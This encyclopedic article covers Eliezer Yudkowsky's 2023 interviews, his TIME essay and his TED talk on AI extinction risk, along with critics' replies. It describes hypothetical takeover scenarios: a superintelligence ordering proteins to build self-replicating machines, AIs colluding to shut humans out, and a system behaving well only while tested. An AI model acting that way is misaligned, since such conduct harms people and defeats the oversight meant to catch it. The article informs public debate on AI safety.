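# Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 interviews and talks on AI extinction, known as the "doom tour"

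## Who Yudkowsky is and what the 2023 appearances were

Between February and July 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, appeared on several podcasts, wrote an article for TIME magazine and gave a TED talk. Each time, he argued that an AI smarter than humanity would kill everyone, and that the way to survive was to stop building towards one. Some people informally call these appearances the "doom tour", though Yudkowsky neither announced nor organised a tour under that name.

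Yudkowsky was 43 and had worked on the subject for more than two decades. He did not attend high school or college. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In a profile later that year, TIME (2023) counted him among the founders of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.

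Yudkowsky published most of his writing online. From 2006 he and Robin Hanson were the main contributors to the blog Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a community blog about rational thinking, where he published hundreds of articles about the dangers of AI. He also wrote a Harry Potter fan-fiction novel that teaches scientific reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on his work in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss it in their undergraduate textbook on AI. People at the AI companies also knew him, and in February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted a selfie with him and the musician Grimes. But people outside these circles would mostly have had to seek out his arguments.

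Yudkowsky defined superintelligence in Bankless' *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the first of the 2023 interviews, as something that can beat any human, and human civilisation as a whole, at every cognitive task. He credited ChatGPT with only "a little bit of general intelligence". ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns to predict text. Engineers train such models by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's numbers step by step to improve its score. Nobody writes the system's goals in by hand or knows how to read them off the numbers afterwards, which is why he kept referring to "giant inscrutable matrices". The kind of danger he had in mind is usually called existential risk, or x-risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future.

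### The two posts of 2022

The pessimism Yudkowsky expressed in his 2023 interviews predated ChatGPT. On 1 April 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, he published a LessWrong post titled *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment in time, and that people working on the problem should stop tying their emotions to survival and try to help humanity "die with dignity".

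Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If *p* is the chance that humanity survives, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. A project that raises the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000 adds one bit. Starting from 50%, one bit raises the chance to 67%, a far bigger gain in probability. Because a doubling counts the same however low the odds are, the scale can be used to keep people going when the position is nearly hopeless. The difference in probability also explains why Yudkowsky had fought hardest, and to some degree burned himself out, while the odds still looked close to even. Now he was taking some time off and "trying a little less hard".

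Much of the rest is a series of questions and answers about how to behave. Yudkowsky told readers not to stake everything on a far-fetched scheme just because the alternative was death, not to go wailing through the streets, and not to lie to keep spirits up. One answer bears directly on what he did in 2023. When an imagined questioner worried that plain talk could drive fools to desperation, Yudkowsky replied that he had tried living by the rule of not panicking people, that it hadn't particularly worked, and that humanity would do slightly better "if we are allowed to talk about these matters plainly". But he predicted in the same discussion that nobody would listen in the end to the people who understood the problem.

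The date of the post caused some confusion about how much of it Yudkowsky meant. His pessimism was real, but a MIRI colleague explained soon afterwards that the title was a joke, since believing in doom is not a strategy. Yudkowsky and MIRI's then head, Nate Soares, endorsed that comment. The closing exchange, which passes the whole post off as a prank, was also a joke. TIME later took the post too literally, reporting that Yudkowsky had announced a change of mission at MIRI and put the chance of survival at 0%, and that none of this was an April Fools' joke. The 0% was a loose way of speaking. Some of his colleagues had been a good deal more hopeful in a survey about a year earlier, in which five MIRI researchers put the risk from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, though that is too small a sample to show much about the institute as a whole.

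Some readers who accepted the bleak odds still disliked the slogan. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, granted for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but objected that this framing was "demotivating and depressing" and so unlikely to help. Before Yudkowsky had appeared on any of the 2023 podcasts, readers were already arguing under the original post about whether he was good at public relations. One reader's brother had decided not to worry about AI at all because Yudkowsky struck him as alarmist and somewhat cult-like. Another reader answered that without Yudkowsky far fewer people would have taken the problem seriously.

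Yudkowsky (2022) made the fuller case two months later in *AGI Ruin*, posted on 5 June, which he called a poorly organised list of rants. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can turn its abilities to at least as wide a range of tasks as people can. *AGI Ruin* gives 43 reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. Yudkowsky set a low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AI that could carry out one great feat of engineering with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he did not require a proof of safety or a machine with perfect human values. He thought people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But scientists normally learn by failing and trying again, and he argued that the first serious failure with a system capable of killing everyone would leave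 nobody to try again.

In one entry in the list, Yudkowsky argued that humanity could not just decide against building AGI, because chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. If the leading companies held back, weaker ones would build it a little later. The only exception he allowed was a complete halt to hardware and software progress across the Earth. In 2022 he mentioned this only in passing, as the condition under which restraint would do more than delay AGI, but in March 2023 he called in TIME for a worldwide halt to the development of powerful AI.

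### How the appearances began

In between, large numbers of people had talked to an AI themselves. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and when Yudkowsky spoke to Bankless, one of the hosts, Ryan Sean Adams, mentioned about 100 million users. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023. Interviewers started with these models. Bankless opened with ChatGPT, and Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, from the end of March, spent the first 39 minutes after the introduction on GPT-4 and whether to open-source it.

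Yudkowsky told the Bankless hosts that he could do podcasts because he was on "something of a sabbatical". He felt burned out after 20 years of the work. When Adams asked what he would do next, Yudkowsky said he might join an AI company or a small research group such as Redwood Research, or perhaps go on writing and explaining why the problem was hard. He did not describe a plan for a publicity campaign.

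TIME's profile describes a more deliberate start to the series. According to the profile, Yudkowsky had given up on making AI safe, decided to spend his time telling people not to make it, and began with Bankless. His own remark to the magazine suggests that the plan became firmer after that interview. He said "I expected to be a tiny voice shouting into the void", but people listened, so he "doubled down". His version fits what he had told the Bankless hosts and is probably the better guide to how the series started.

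His institute moved the same way. By October MIRI (2023) reported that it had shifted its focus towards "broad public communication", and in a later strategy update it said this work supported its government policy aims. In a newsletter MIRI credited the TIME article with starting the new outreach, but the Bankless interview came out five weeks earlier and appears under February in MIRI's own list of appearances.

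### Dates, hosts and audiences

MIRI lists the month and length of every item below except the debate on Accursed Farms, which it leaves out.

| Date in 2023 | Appearance | Host or setting | Length | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Bankless, "We're All Gonna Die" | Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman | 1 h 49 min | Cryptocurrency investors |
| 29 March | TIME, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" | Article by Yudkowsky | 11-minute read | General news readers |
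| 30 March | Lex Fridman Podcast, episode 368 | Lex Fridman | 3 h 18 min | Broad audience for science and technology |
| 6 April | Dwarkesh Podcast | Dwarkesh Patel | 4 h 3 min | Listeners with some grounding in AI |
| April | Center for the Future Mind | Live question session, Florida Atlantic University | 1 h 5 min | University audience |
| 17 to 21 April (conference); 11 July (official video) | TED2023, "Will superintelligent AI end the world?" | TED | 11 min | Conference-goers, then TED's online viewers |
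| 6 May | The Logan Bartlett Show | Logan Bartlett, investor at Redpoint Ventures | 3 h 13 min | Technology and start-up listeners |
| May | The Fox News Rundown | Fox News | 23 min | General audience new to the subject |
| May | EconTalk | Russ Roberts | 1 h 18 min | Listeners interested in economics |
| July | The David Pakman Show | David Pakman | 19 min | Followers of political talk |
| July | The Guardian, "Five ways AI might destroy the world" | Short essay beside four by other writers | 10-minute read (all five) | General news readers |
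| July | Bloomberg AI IRL | Bloomberg | 24 min | Business viewers |
| July | The Week in 60 Minutes | The Spectator | 14 min | Followers of British politics |
| July | Hold These Truths | Dan Crenshaw, Republican member of Congress | 1 h 1 min | Followers of American politics |
| July | Conversations with Coleman | Coleman Hughes, with Scott Aaronson and Gary Marcus | 1 h 38 min | General audience for ideas |
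| Day unconfirmed | Debate on Accursed Farms | Ross Scott | Unconfirmed | Followers of a YouTube channel about video games |

The recordings on MIRI's list run to nearly 19 hours, more than 12 of them with Bankless, Fridman, Patel and Bartlett. Until early May, then, Yudkowsky mostly spoke at great length to people who already followed technology. Broadcasters and political shows came later and gave him much less time, often under half an hour.

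The hosts' preparation varied widely. Adams said in the introduction to the Bankless episode that he didn't know enough to disagree with Yudkowsky. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), Patel spent four hours giving reasons why AI might not kill everyone. According to the notes to *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Explains How AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2023), Bartlett wanted to bridge the divide between people who think humanity is headed for disaster and people who see no great problem. He ended by asking what part venture capitalists like himself were playing. MIRI recommends the Bartlett interview as possibly the best long video introduction to the subject, and advises newcomers not to start with Patel's.

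It is hard to tell how many people the interview reached. An undated saved copy of the YouTube page for Bankless (2023) shows 294,537 views, which leaves out everyone who listened to the audio version. LessWrong users posted *Full Transcript* because, in their words, the episode had "gotten a lot of traction".

### The name "doom tour"

Nobody is known to have used the phrase "doom tour" in 2023, and its origin is unknown. At the time, one LessWrong reader called the Patel interview part of "a real media blitz tour", another wrote that Yudkowsky had been "on a podcast tour of late", and TIME called the appearances "something of a media blitz".

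"Doom" was already a common word in these arguments. People who follow AI compare estimates of "p(doom)", the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe. A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction, and people who use the word mostly mean it dismissively. Accelerationists take the opposite position and want AI developed as fast as possible. The phrase "doom tour" could as easily be a critic's insult as a sympathiser's dark joke.

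"Tour" is more misleading than "doom" because it suggests that the appearances were planned as a series. The Bankless hosts learned only after they stopped recording that Yudkowsky was willing to come back for a second session with their listeners, and he said he had only a few days to write the TED talk.

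## February 2023: the Bankless interview and the case for extinction

The Bankless hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, meant to start with ChatGPT and move on to cryptocurrency, their usual subject, including whether AIs might one day turn a system of programmable money against people. They barely reached that subject, because once Yudkowsky had explained what he expected to happen, the rest of the agenda seemed pointless to them. Adams recorded a warning to play before the episode, telling people not to listen if they weren't ready for "an existential crisis". He felt like a patient whose doctor had just told him his illness was terminal. Hoffman took it more lightly. When Adams read out the usual legal notice that crypto is risky, Hoffman added that it was apparently not as risky as AI. One listener put the difference in their reactions down to Adams having children.

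Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would get what it wanted whatever people did. Nobody knew how to make it want anything in particular, so it would probably want something unrelated to people, and it would use up the Earth, and everyone on it, to get that. Engineers would have no chance to learn from the mistake, and companies and governments would find it very hard to agree to stop development beforehand.

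### Stockfish and the certainty of losing

Yudkowsky began with market prices, which his audience knew well. An ordinary investor can't reliably tell that Microsoft's shares are too cheap, because the price already reflects whatever that investor knows. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, has the same kind of advantage in choosing moves. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, but only a player at least as good could predict its next move. Yudkowsky asked listeners to imagine an AI with that advantage over all of humanity in every field.

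Yudkowsky did not claim to know how a superintelligence would kill people, but he gave an example. The AI emails instructions to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, then pays someone to mix the proteins when they arrive in the post. The mixture builds microscopic machines that multiply using sunlight and air, and a few days later everyone dies in the same second. He said this was how the disaster would happen if the AI were only as smart as he was. He called the machines "diamondoid bacteria". One reader who looked up the phrase found it used only by Yudkowsky and people quoting him.

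The chess analogy depends on other parts of Yudkowsky's argument. In chess, one player's win is the other's loss, but people lose to a superintelligence only if it wants something incompatible with their survival. The analogy also assumes that the superintelligence is better than people at practically everything. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, addressed this assumption in a long reply to the episode in March 2023. GPT-4 could beat most people in a range of difficult exams but couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence. Pope expected AI to keep improving unevenly, and thought a system could transform the world, or endanger it, while still being worse than people at some things. Uneven progress makes danger possible sooner than Yudkowsky's definition suggests, but makes a perfect, invisible victory less likely.

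### Condoms, ice cream and strawberries

The argument therefore depends mostly on Yudkowsky's claim about what an AI would want, which he supported with the example of human evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans only to leave more copies of their genes, yet for almost all of history nobody knew what a gene was. People instead acquired drives, such as hunger and sexual desire, that happened to lead to more descendants in their ancestors' environment. Now that circumstances have changed, people still have sex, but they use condoms, and men aren't eager to donate to sperm banks. The taste for sugar, salt and fat that once led people to honey and cooked gazelle now leads them to ice cream, which has more of all three together than anything their ancestors ate.

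Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to do something similar, or something weirder. An AI might behave as its makers wanted during training and then pursue something else in new situations. As a "very unreliable wild guess", he suggested that an AI trained hard to predict humans might come to like tiny things that counted as human by its own standards but were much easier to predict. He saw no law of nature that would make a mind trained for a goal want that goal.

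Yudkowsky thought that people did not know how to give a powerful AI even one limited aim that involved none of the subtleties of human morality. His example was to make a copy of a strawberry, identical down to its cells, without destroying the world. An AI would need to invent new technology to do this, so nobody could make the task safe by keeping the AI stupid.

Pope objected that evolution and AI training do different things. He compared the human genome to the code that sets up an AI's training, and the connections in a person's brain to the AI's adjustable numbers. Evolution selects genomes and passes on almost nothing that a person learns, so each child's brain has to learn afresh. Someone alive today is therefore a new system that has learned in a new environment, not one trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the numbers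 that hold what the AI has learned. An engineer can also reward an AI for acting on human values that it already has some idea of, while evolution could never reward our ancestors for caring about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it.

On this view, people learn to seek out ice cream because the brain's reward circuits respond when they eat it. The lesson Pope drew for AI was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admitted that this was not easy, since engineers often use reward systems that are themselves trained and whose exact workings they don't know. That is a large concession, because an engineer who can't tell what the system rewards may reward the wrong thing without noticing.

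He also rejected the strawberry task as a test, because no human has ever grown up wanting only to copy strawberries and there is hardly any data showing what such a mind would do. There is a great deal of data on people following instructions, doing science and trying not to break things, so Pope would train an AI on those broader aims first and then give it the strawberry task.

Yudkowsky and Pope agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Pope thought that training a system on an objective almost never makes it want to maximise that objective. GPT models predict text, but he saw no sign that they want to, as water runs downhill without wanting to. This counts against Yudkowsky's guess about tiny pseudo-humans, but it supports his more general claim that a mind does not simply adopt the aim of its training. They disagree about what it acquires instead. Yudkowsky expected something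 alien, drawn from a vast range of possible minds, while Pope expected something fairly close to human, because the AI learns from human writing by a process that has a good deal in common with how brains learn. When Hoffman raised the point about human writing in a follow-up session, Yudkowsky called it "a distant glimmer of hope". He thought a model that predicts people must understand something about their values, but he knew of no way to make that understanding control what the AI does.

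Yudkowsky never properly answered Pope on evolution in their exchange. He said the reply was long and asked for its strongest point. Pope offered a passage on whether current AIs improve themselves, but said he would most like an answer on evolution. Yudkowsky responded only to the passage, saying that Pope had misunderstood him. He also thought it odd to criticize an off-the-cuff podcast when *AGI Ruin* was available, but Pope had already published a reply to its entry on evolution. The analogy returned in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. One response to the book, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, proposes that training is more like the work of an animal breeder. This seems a fairer comparison, since a breeder can look at the animals and choose among them. It isn't entirely reassuring, because breeders have produced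 dogs with severe breathing problems as well as friendly ones.

### Why indifference would be enough

Adams asked why the AI would hate people. Yudkowsky replied that it wouldn't, but that people are made of atoms "it can use for something else". An AI that cared only about some other thing could nearly always get a little more of it by taking the matter and energy that keep people alive.

Listeners wondered why a superintelligence couldn't just leave Earth and ignore us. Yudkowsky agreed that it could if it wanted to, but said that using up the energy on the Earth's surface on the way out would let it colonise the universe slightly earlier. He also agreed that it would need to care about people only a tiny bit to spare them, but he thought this was no easier to arrange than making it care completely. He compared this to a computer that runs Windows 11 only a fraction of the time, which still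 needs somebody to write all of Windows 11. The fact that humans keep cows didn't reassure him either. Humans can't yet design something better than a cow for turning grass into meat, whereas a superintelligence could design something better than people for anything they might do for it.

This step is sound if the AI has no concern for people. It is less convincing if the AI has picked up a partial and distorted version of human concern, which is more likely if Pope is right. The software comparison works only if engineers either write concern for people in full or leave it out entirely. Training on human writing may well instil some of it, even if nobody knows how to instil all of it. It is hard to say whether a little muddled concern would keep people alive or lead to something unpleasant in its own way.

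### No second try, and the trouble with gold

On Bankless, Yudkowsky argued, as he had in *AGI Ruin*, that the first real failure would leave no chance to try again, and he used the history of AI to explain why this mattered. In the 1950s the founders of the field thought that ten researchers could make substantial progress on problems such as language in one summer, but it took about 70 years. He put this down to the optimism people usually have when starting on a new problem, not to stupidity. He thought people could solve alignment too if they had 50 years and unlimited retries, but that the first team of optimists would destroy the world.

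Yudkowsky admitted that he was certainly wrong about something, but took little comfort from it. When people build their first rocket, he said, a mistake rarely makes it fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope replied that Yudkowsky was an onlooker giving reasons why the rocket would fail, not one of its builders, so finding a mistake in those reasons should make everyone more hopeful. Pope is right about that, although mistakes by the builders still make a crash more likely.

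The two also disagreed about whether computer security is a good model for alignment. Yudkowsky pictured people who install a password file, call the system secure and never meet a clever attacker. Pope pointed out that security is hard because attackers adapt, so a defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none. He argued that nobody searches a training method for gaps the way attackers do, unless the training has already produced a hostile AI. Pope thought a method that gave AIs decent values 99% of the time would be very close to a solution, though this would be less reassuring if the remaining 1% included a system that could kill everyone.

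Adams then asked why the people building AI couldn't all agree to be careful, when the world had lived with nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Yudkowsky thought AI was much harder to control, because everyone understands what a nuclear war would do and nobody makes money by starting a small one. For a closer comparison, he asked listeners to imagine that people could build nuclear weapons out of laundry detergent. Heaps of detergent would produce gold, and larger heaps would produce more, until one grew large enough to ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Nobody would be able to calculate that size, and some of the people with the largest heaps would make fun of the danger.

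The detergent stands for computer chips, which are widely available, and the gold for the profits from AI. The analogy assumes that a fatal size exists, so it can't show that one does. But it does explain why people would find it so hard to stop if there were one, since they would have to give up real money today because of a limit that nobody could identify. Yudkowsky thought the world would need the kind of treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to use nuclear weapons against Russia if Russia built too large a cluster of AI chips, and he could not see how the world might get to one. He told the hosts that anyone hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem, though five weeks later he called for one in TIME.

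### Hanson and the world of many AIs

Adams also asked why people couldn't build good AIs to fight the bad ones. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knew how to build a good one. He said there would never be 20 good AIs ready to deal with the first bad one, because the first very powerful AI would be bad and would kill everyone before anybody could build another.

Robin Hanson, a George Mason University economist who used to argue with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias, disagreed with this picture in Bankless' *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), the sequel released in April. He hadn't gone through the first episode, so he described the scenario as he knew it from their earlier debates. In his version, an AI no more impressive than many others starts improving itself and finds a method so good that it overtakes all the world's other AIs combined. He argued that most inventions are small, help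 with only a few things and soon stop yielding improvements. This one would have to be enormous, work for nearly everything and keep yielding improvements until the system was perhaps ten billion times better. The owners would have to notice nothing while using and testing the system. It would also have to turn from a tool into an agent with its own plans, and its goals, presumably friendly at first, would have to change completely. Hanson thought each assumption was somewhat unlikely and the combination very unlikely.

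Some of them don't belong to the argument Yudkowsky made on Bankless. He said that an AI's makers would never have given it the right goals, not that it would start out friendly and then change. The owners in his detergent story don't need to be oblivious either, since they can see their heaps growing and like the gold. Hanson's objection is much stronger against the sudden ending. For everyone to die in the same second, with no warning and no resistance from other AIs, one system would need an extraordinary lead.

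Yudkowsky's best evidence for such a lead was the board game Go. AI programs went from competing with professionals to challenging the world champion in about a year, and a later program, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself from scratch in three days. Pope persuasively replies that Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play itself millions of times and score every game. Scientific discoveries can't be scored automatically at that speed and scale.

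Hanson expected there to be many AIs and thought this might protect people. On Bankless he compared humans in such a future to retirees. Workers could kill all the retirees and take their savings, but they don't, partly because the same laws protect workers from one another and everyone would wonder who was next. AIs that had conflicts with one another would also need laws and property, and might leave people alone for the same reason. But Hanson also expected our descendants, including artificial ones, to end up with values very different from ours, perhaps much sooner than most people imagine. He thought a war between humans and robots was far more likely than Yudkowsky's scenario of a takeover by a single AI.

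Other writers have since developed the idea about property. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues for giving AIs property rights so that they depend on the system and have a reason not to rob or kill the people who share it. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, are less confident than Hanson that peace would come about by itself. Their article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) uses game theory to argue that humans and AIs start out in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by destroying or disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would lose a lot in the fight. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, because a long series of small, profitable trades would give both sides something to lose.

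Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AIs could cooperate with each other and leave humans out, perhaps by building one successor that shares all their goals. They still find it plausible that a single AI will dominate, but they don't insist on it. Their reply has some historical support. European settlers in North America upheld one another's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there. Humans would probably be safe only for as long as AIs found it difficult or disadvantageous to exclude them from such protections.

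Hanson's objection therefore doesn't remove much of the danger, but it weakens the claim that there will be no second try. If AI improves gradually and many groups develop it, weaker systems will probably fail first, in ways that people can survive and study. Yudkowsky doubted that people would learn much from such failures, citing how little the United States had learned from COVID. Failing to learn is a reason for pessimism, but a weaker one than having no second try.

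### Language models in 2023 and 2026

Yudkowsky was not worried about ChatGPT because he thought it wasn't smart enough "to do anything really wrong". He considered language models too unreliable for jobs that needed 99.999% accuracy, though they suited those where 80% was enough. He hoped that progress would stall for ten years, but he expected some of the investment in AI to produce something. He didn't think that this line of technology would end the world, "but maybe it does, in like GPT-7".

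By late 2026, language models were nonetheless doing serious work, including long programming tasks. They still made mistakes, but much useful work evidently doesn't need anything close to 99.999% reliability.

So Yudkowsky was right that the money would achieve something, but he probably underrated the existing technology. Pope, who thought existing methods could achieve a lot, did better here. Hanson's record is mixed. In the weeks between the two Bankless episodes, Hanson (2023) responded to the general alarm about chatbots in *AI risk, again*. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from a reader who still sided with Yudkowsky, quotes him as expecting the world economy to enter a transition of about ten years at some point "in the next few centuries", and then to double every few months. Hanson thought ten years would give ordinary testing plenty of time to catch alignment problems. As he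 expected, progress since then has come from several competing companies rather than one runaway system. But "centuries" now looks much too slow, and companies build general-purpose agents on purpose, so a tool no longer has to turn into an agent by accident.

Yudkowsky refused to give the hosts a date. He said that extinction might come in three years or in 15, and that he couldn't really see it taking 50 without some other catastrophe. The three years ended in February 2026. He was more precise about the order of events, predicting that a superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AIs had killed a million people. So far neither has happened.

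## March to July 2023: the TIME article, the long interviews and the TED talk

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter warned of AI-made propaganda, mass automation of jobs and a loss of control over society, and recommended audits, regulation and public money for safety research. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

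Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected everyone who had signed, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The letter was about AI that can compete with humans, but he was worried about what comes after that. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to GPT-4, and he thought that making a superintelligence safe, in the minimal sense that it doesn't kill everyone, could easily take half as long. He would have backed a plan that needed only a six-month pause, but he knew of none.

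Others disliked the letter for different reasons. Sam Altman thought it lacked technical detail about where to pause, and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru thought it emphasized a science-fiction scenario over harm that AI was already doing. The laboratories didn't pause, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

### What Yudkowsky asked for instead

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods improved. If engineers learn to train the same system with half the computation, the cap has to halve to keep preventing anyone from training it. If he could have set the rules freely, he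 might have exempted AIs trained only on biology, provided that they never learned to talk or plan, but he would have dropped the exemption if it complicated matters.

In February Yudkowsky had told the Bankless hosts that a political solution was hopeless. Patel, who recorded his interview the day after the article appeared, asked what the point of the article was if governments were unlikely to agree. Yudkowsky said friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry responded to the danger by saying maybe nobody should build the thing. He had assumed that a halt had no popular support, and now thought he might have been wrong. He still didn't expect governments to adopt his proposal.

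Patel worried that calling for a halt while the systems were harmless would look like crying wolf, and suggested waiting for something like GPT-6. Yudkowsky agreed that existing systems weren't dangerous, and thought GPT-5 probably wouldn't end the world either. But he argued that nobody could predict what GPT-5 would be able to do, and that by then companies might have built its predecessors into everything, which would make a halt harder. This is a good answer, and companies did build language models into many products before GPT-5 arrived. Patel had a point too, since every harmless release makes the next warning a little harder to believe.

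Patel made a stronger argument with the example of Iran. Yudkowsky had repeated his comparison of AI to nuclear weapons that produce gold until they get too big. Patel pointed out that nuclear technology also produces something valuable, cheap energy, yet other countries had tried hard to stop Iran from enriching uranium. Yudkowsky replied that experts know which nuclear plants are harmless, while nobody knows how many GPUs are too many. Countries would argue about the limit for that reason, but they could agree on a cautious one without knowing the exact number. Patel's example therefore makes the TIME proposal look less hopeless than Yudkowsky thought.

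### The airstrike

The most disputed passage of the series concerns a country that refuses to join the agreement and builds a large GPU cluster. Yudkowsky wrote that other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war less than a breach of the ban. He added that diplomats should treat preventing human extinction from AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk" of such an exchange.

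Within a day, people on Twitter were quoting this as a call for violence, and some said he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that wouldn't sign. Yudkowsky answered in two notes on the TIME article. He argued that all law ultimately depends on force, because people who break it go to jail, and that he had been open about this so critics could decide whether his proposal was worth it. He wanted allied governments to use conventional weapons, and the nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by the other country. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

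The article supports him on both points. It addresses governments throughout, and it never suggests that a private person should attack anything or proposes a nuclear strike. But readers were right to think he would risk a nuclear war rather than let a data centre run, and his second note goes further than the article. He wrote that if Britain, the United States and China came to believe that a Russian cluster might kill everyone, they would not let Russia build it, even if they were certain that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons.

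Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely the cluster is to kill everyone. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill two billion of the world's eight billion people, and that the strike would completely remove the danger from AI. Counting only people alive today, a strike that is certain to start the war is justified if the cluster has more than a 25% chance of killing everyone. If the strike has only a 10% chance of starting the war, the threshold falls to 2.5%. Somebody who thinks the risk is 5%, as Quintin Pope did, would support the strike if the chance of war were 10%, but not if war were certain. Yudkowsky thought extinction was close to certain, so he would support it in both cases. A real strike would remove only part of the danger, because somebody else could build another cluster, so both thresholds would be higher.

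Yudkowsky's use of the word "treaty" also makes the plan sound more ordinary than it is. At TED he said that all international agreements tend to rest on force in the end, but many agreements on trade and climate rest on mutual benefit and a wish to stay on good terms. He had already conceded in the second note that an alliance which threatens countries outside its agreement would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 as his precedent, but it is not a very close one, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

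Yudkowsky was still arguing about the article in 2026. In his essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he recalled that TIME had given him one day to write it, and complained that opponents had invented quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres. The first is a misquotation, though fairly close to the airstrike he described, and it leaves out that governments would be enforcing a ban. The second is wrong about the article but has some basis in what he said elsewhere. A reader of the essay pointed out that on Bankless, Yudkowsky had imagined a treaty backed by nuclear weapons. Another reader replied with Yudkowsky's retraction, in which he said that he hadn't remembered the remark and had been speaking off the cuff about a world that had somehow survived, and took it back and apologised.

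The host at TED asked Yudkowsky whether he drew a line anywhere, or whether anything was justified to stop the disaster. Yudkowsky said he didn't think "anything" would work. Stopping it would take states and international agreements, he said, and the decisive argument against individual violence was that it would fail. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* explains why. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close his laboratory, Google would replace him. If someone wrecked one company, its rivals would buy the chips instead. Even a ban that left out a single country would leave everyone in danger, so an attack on one building or person could at most delay extinction slightly.

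If AI development is as competitive as Yudkowsky believes, this argument is sound. Some readers still found it an uncomfortable way to reject terrorism, because it seems to leave open what he would say if terrorism worked. When people asked him that, he pointed to an old essay in which he argued that the ends don't justify the means among humans. It would have been better if he had said so on the TED stage too.

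The dispute resumed after an attack on Sam Altman's property in 2026. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira debated the article with John Alioto, an AI engineer who considered it violent rhetoric that had helped cause the attack. Shapira thought it only described how any strictly enforced treaty has to work. Shapira is right about what the article proposes, but Alioto's charge is partly about its effect on readers, and even a careful description of lawful force might encourage someone who is already looking for a reason to attack.

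### GPT-4 and the lessons of weak systems

In *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yudkowsky mostly repeated earlier arguments, but he was unusually frank about having been surprised. He had expected general intelligence to arrive after several more discoveries, the last of which would produce something clearly general. Instead, OpenAI had apparently used much the same design as GPT-3 with far more computing power and got a system on the borderline of general intelligence. He told Dwarkesh Patel that he was no longer willing to say that GPT-6 wouldn't end the world. He also expected AI to stay "in a near-human place" for longer than he used to think, and explained that he had found it easier to picture a machine with every ability than one with a strange selection of them.

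Yudkowsky said that this had changed his view of intelligence very little. Patel asked what would have made him more hopeful, and suggested that he was treating the evidence like a witch trial, where the accused is guilty whether she burns or not. Yudkowsky answered that he would have been much more hopeful if AI had developed from the programs of 2001, because people could often tell why those programs did what they did. That answers Patel's objection, but slower progress is still good news, because it makes the sudden ending he predicted less likely and gives people more failures to learn from, as Hanson had argued.

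Fridman's best objection was that if weak systems come first, researchers can practise on them and learn how alignment works before lives depend on it. Yudkowsky replied that strong systems will differ from weak ones in important ways, so a method that works on weak systems may fail on strong ones. Researchers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to kill them or while they can contain it, but they want to know how it will behave when neither is true. A system clever enough to understand the test might also behave well only because it is being tested.

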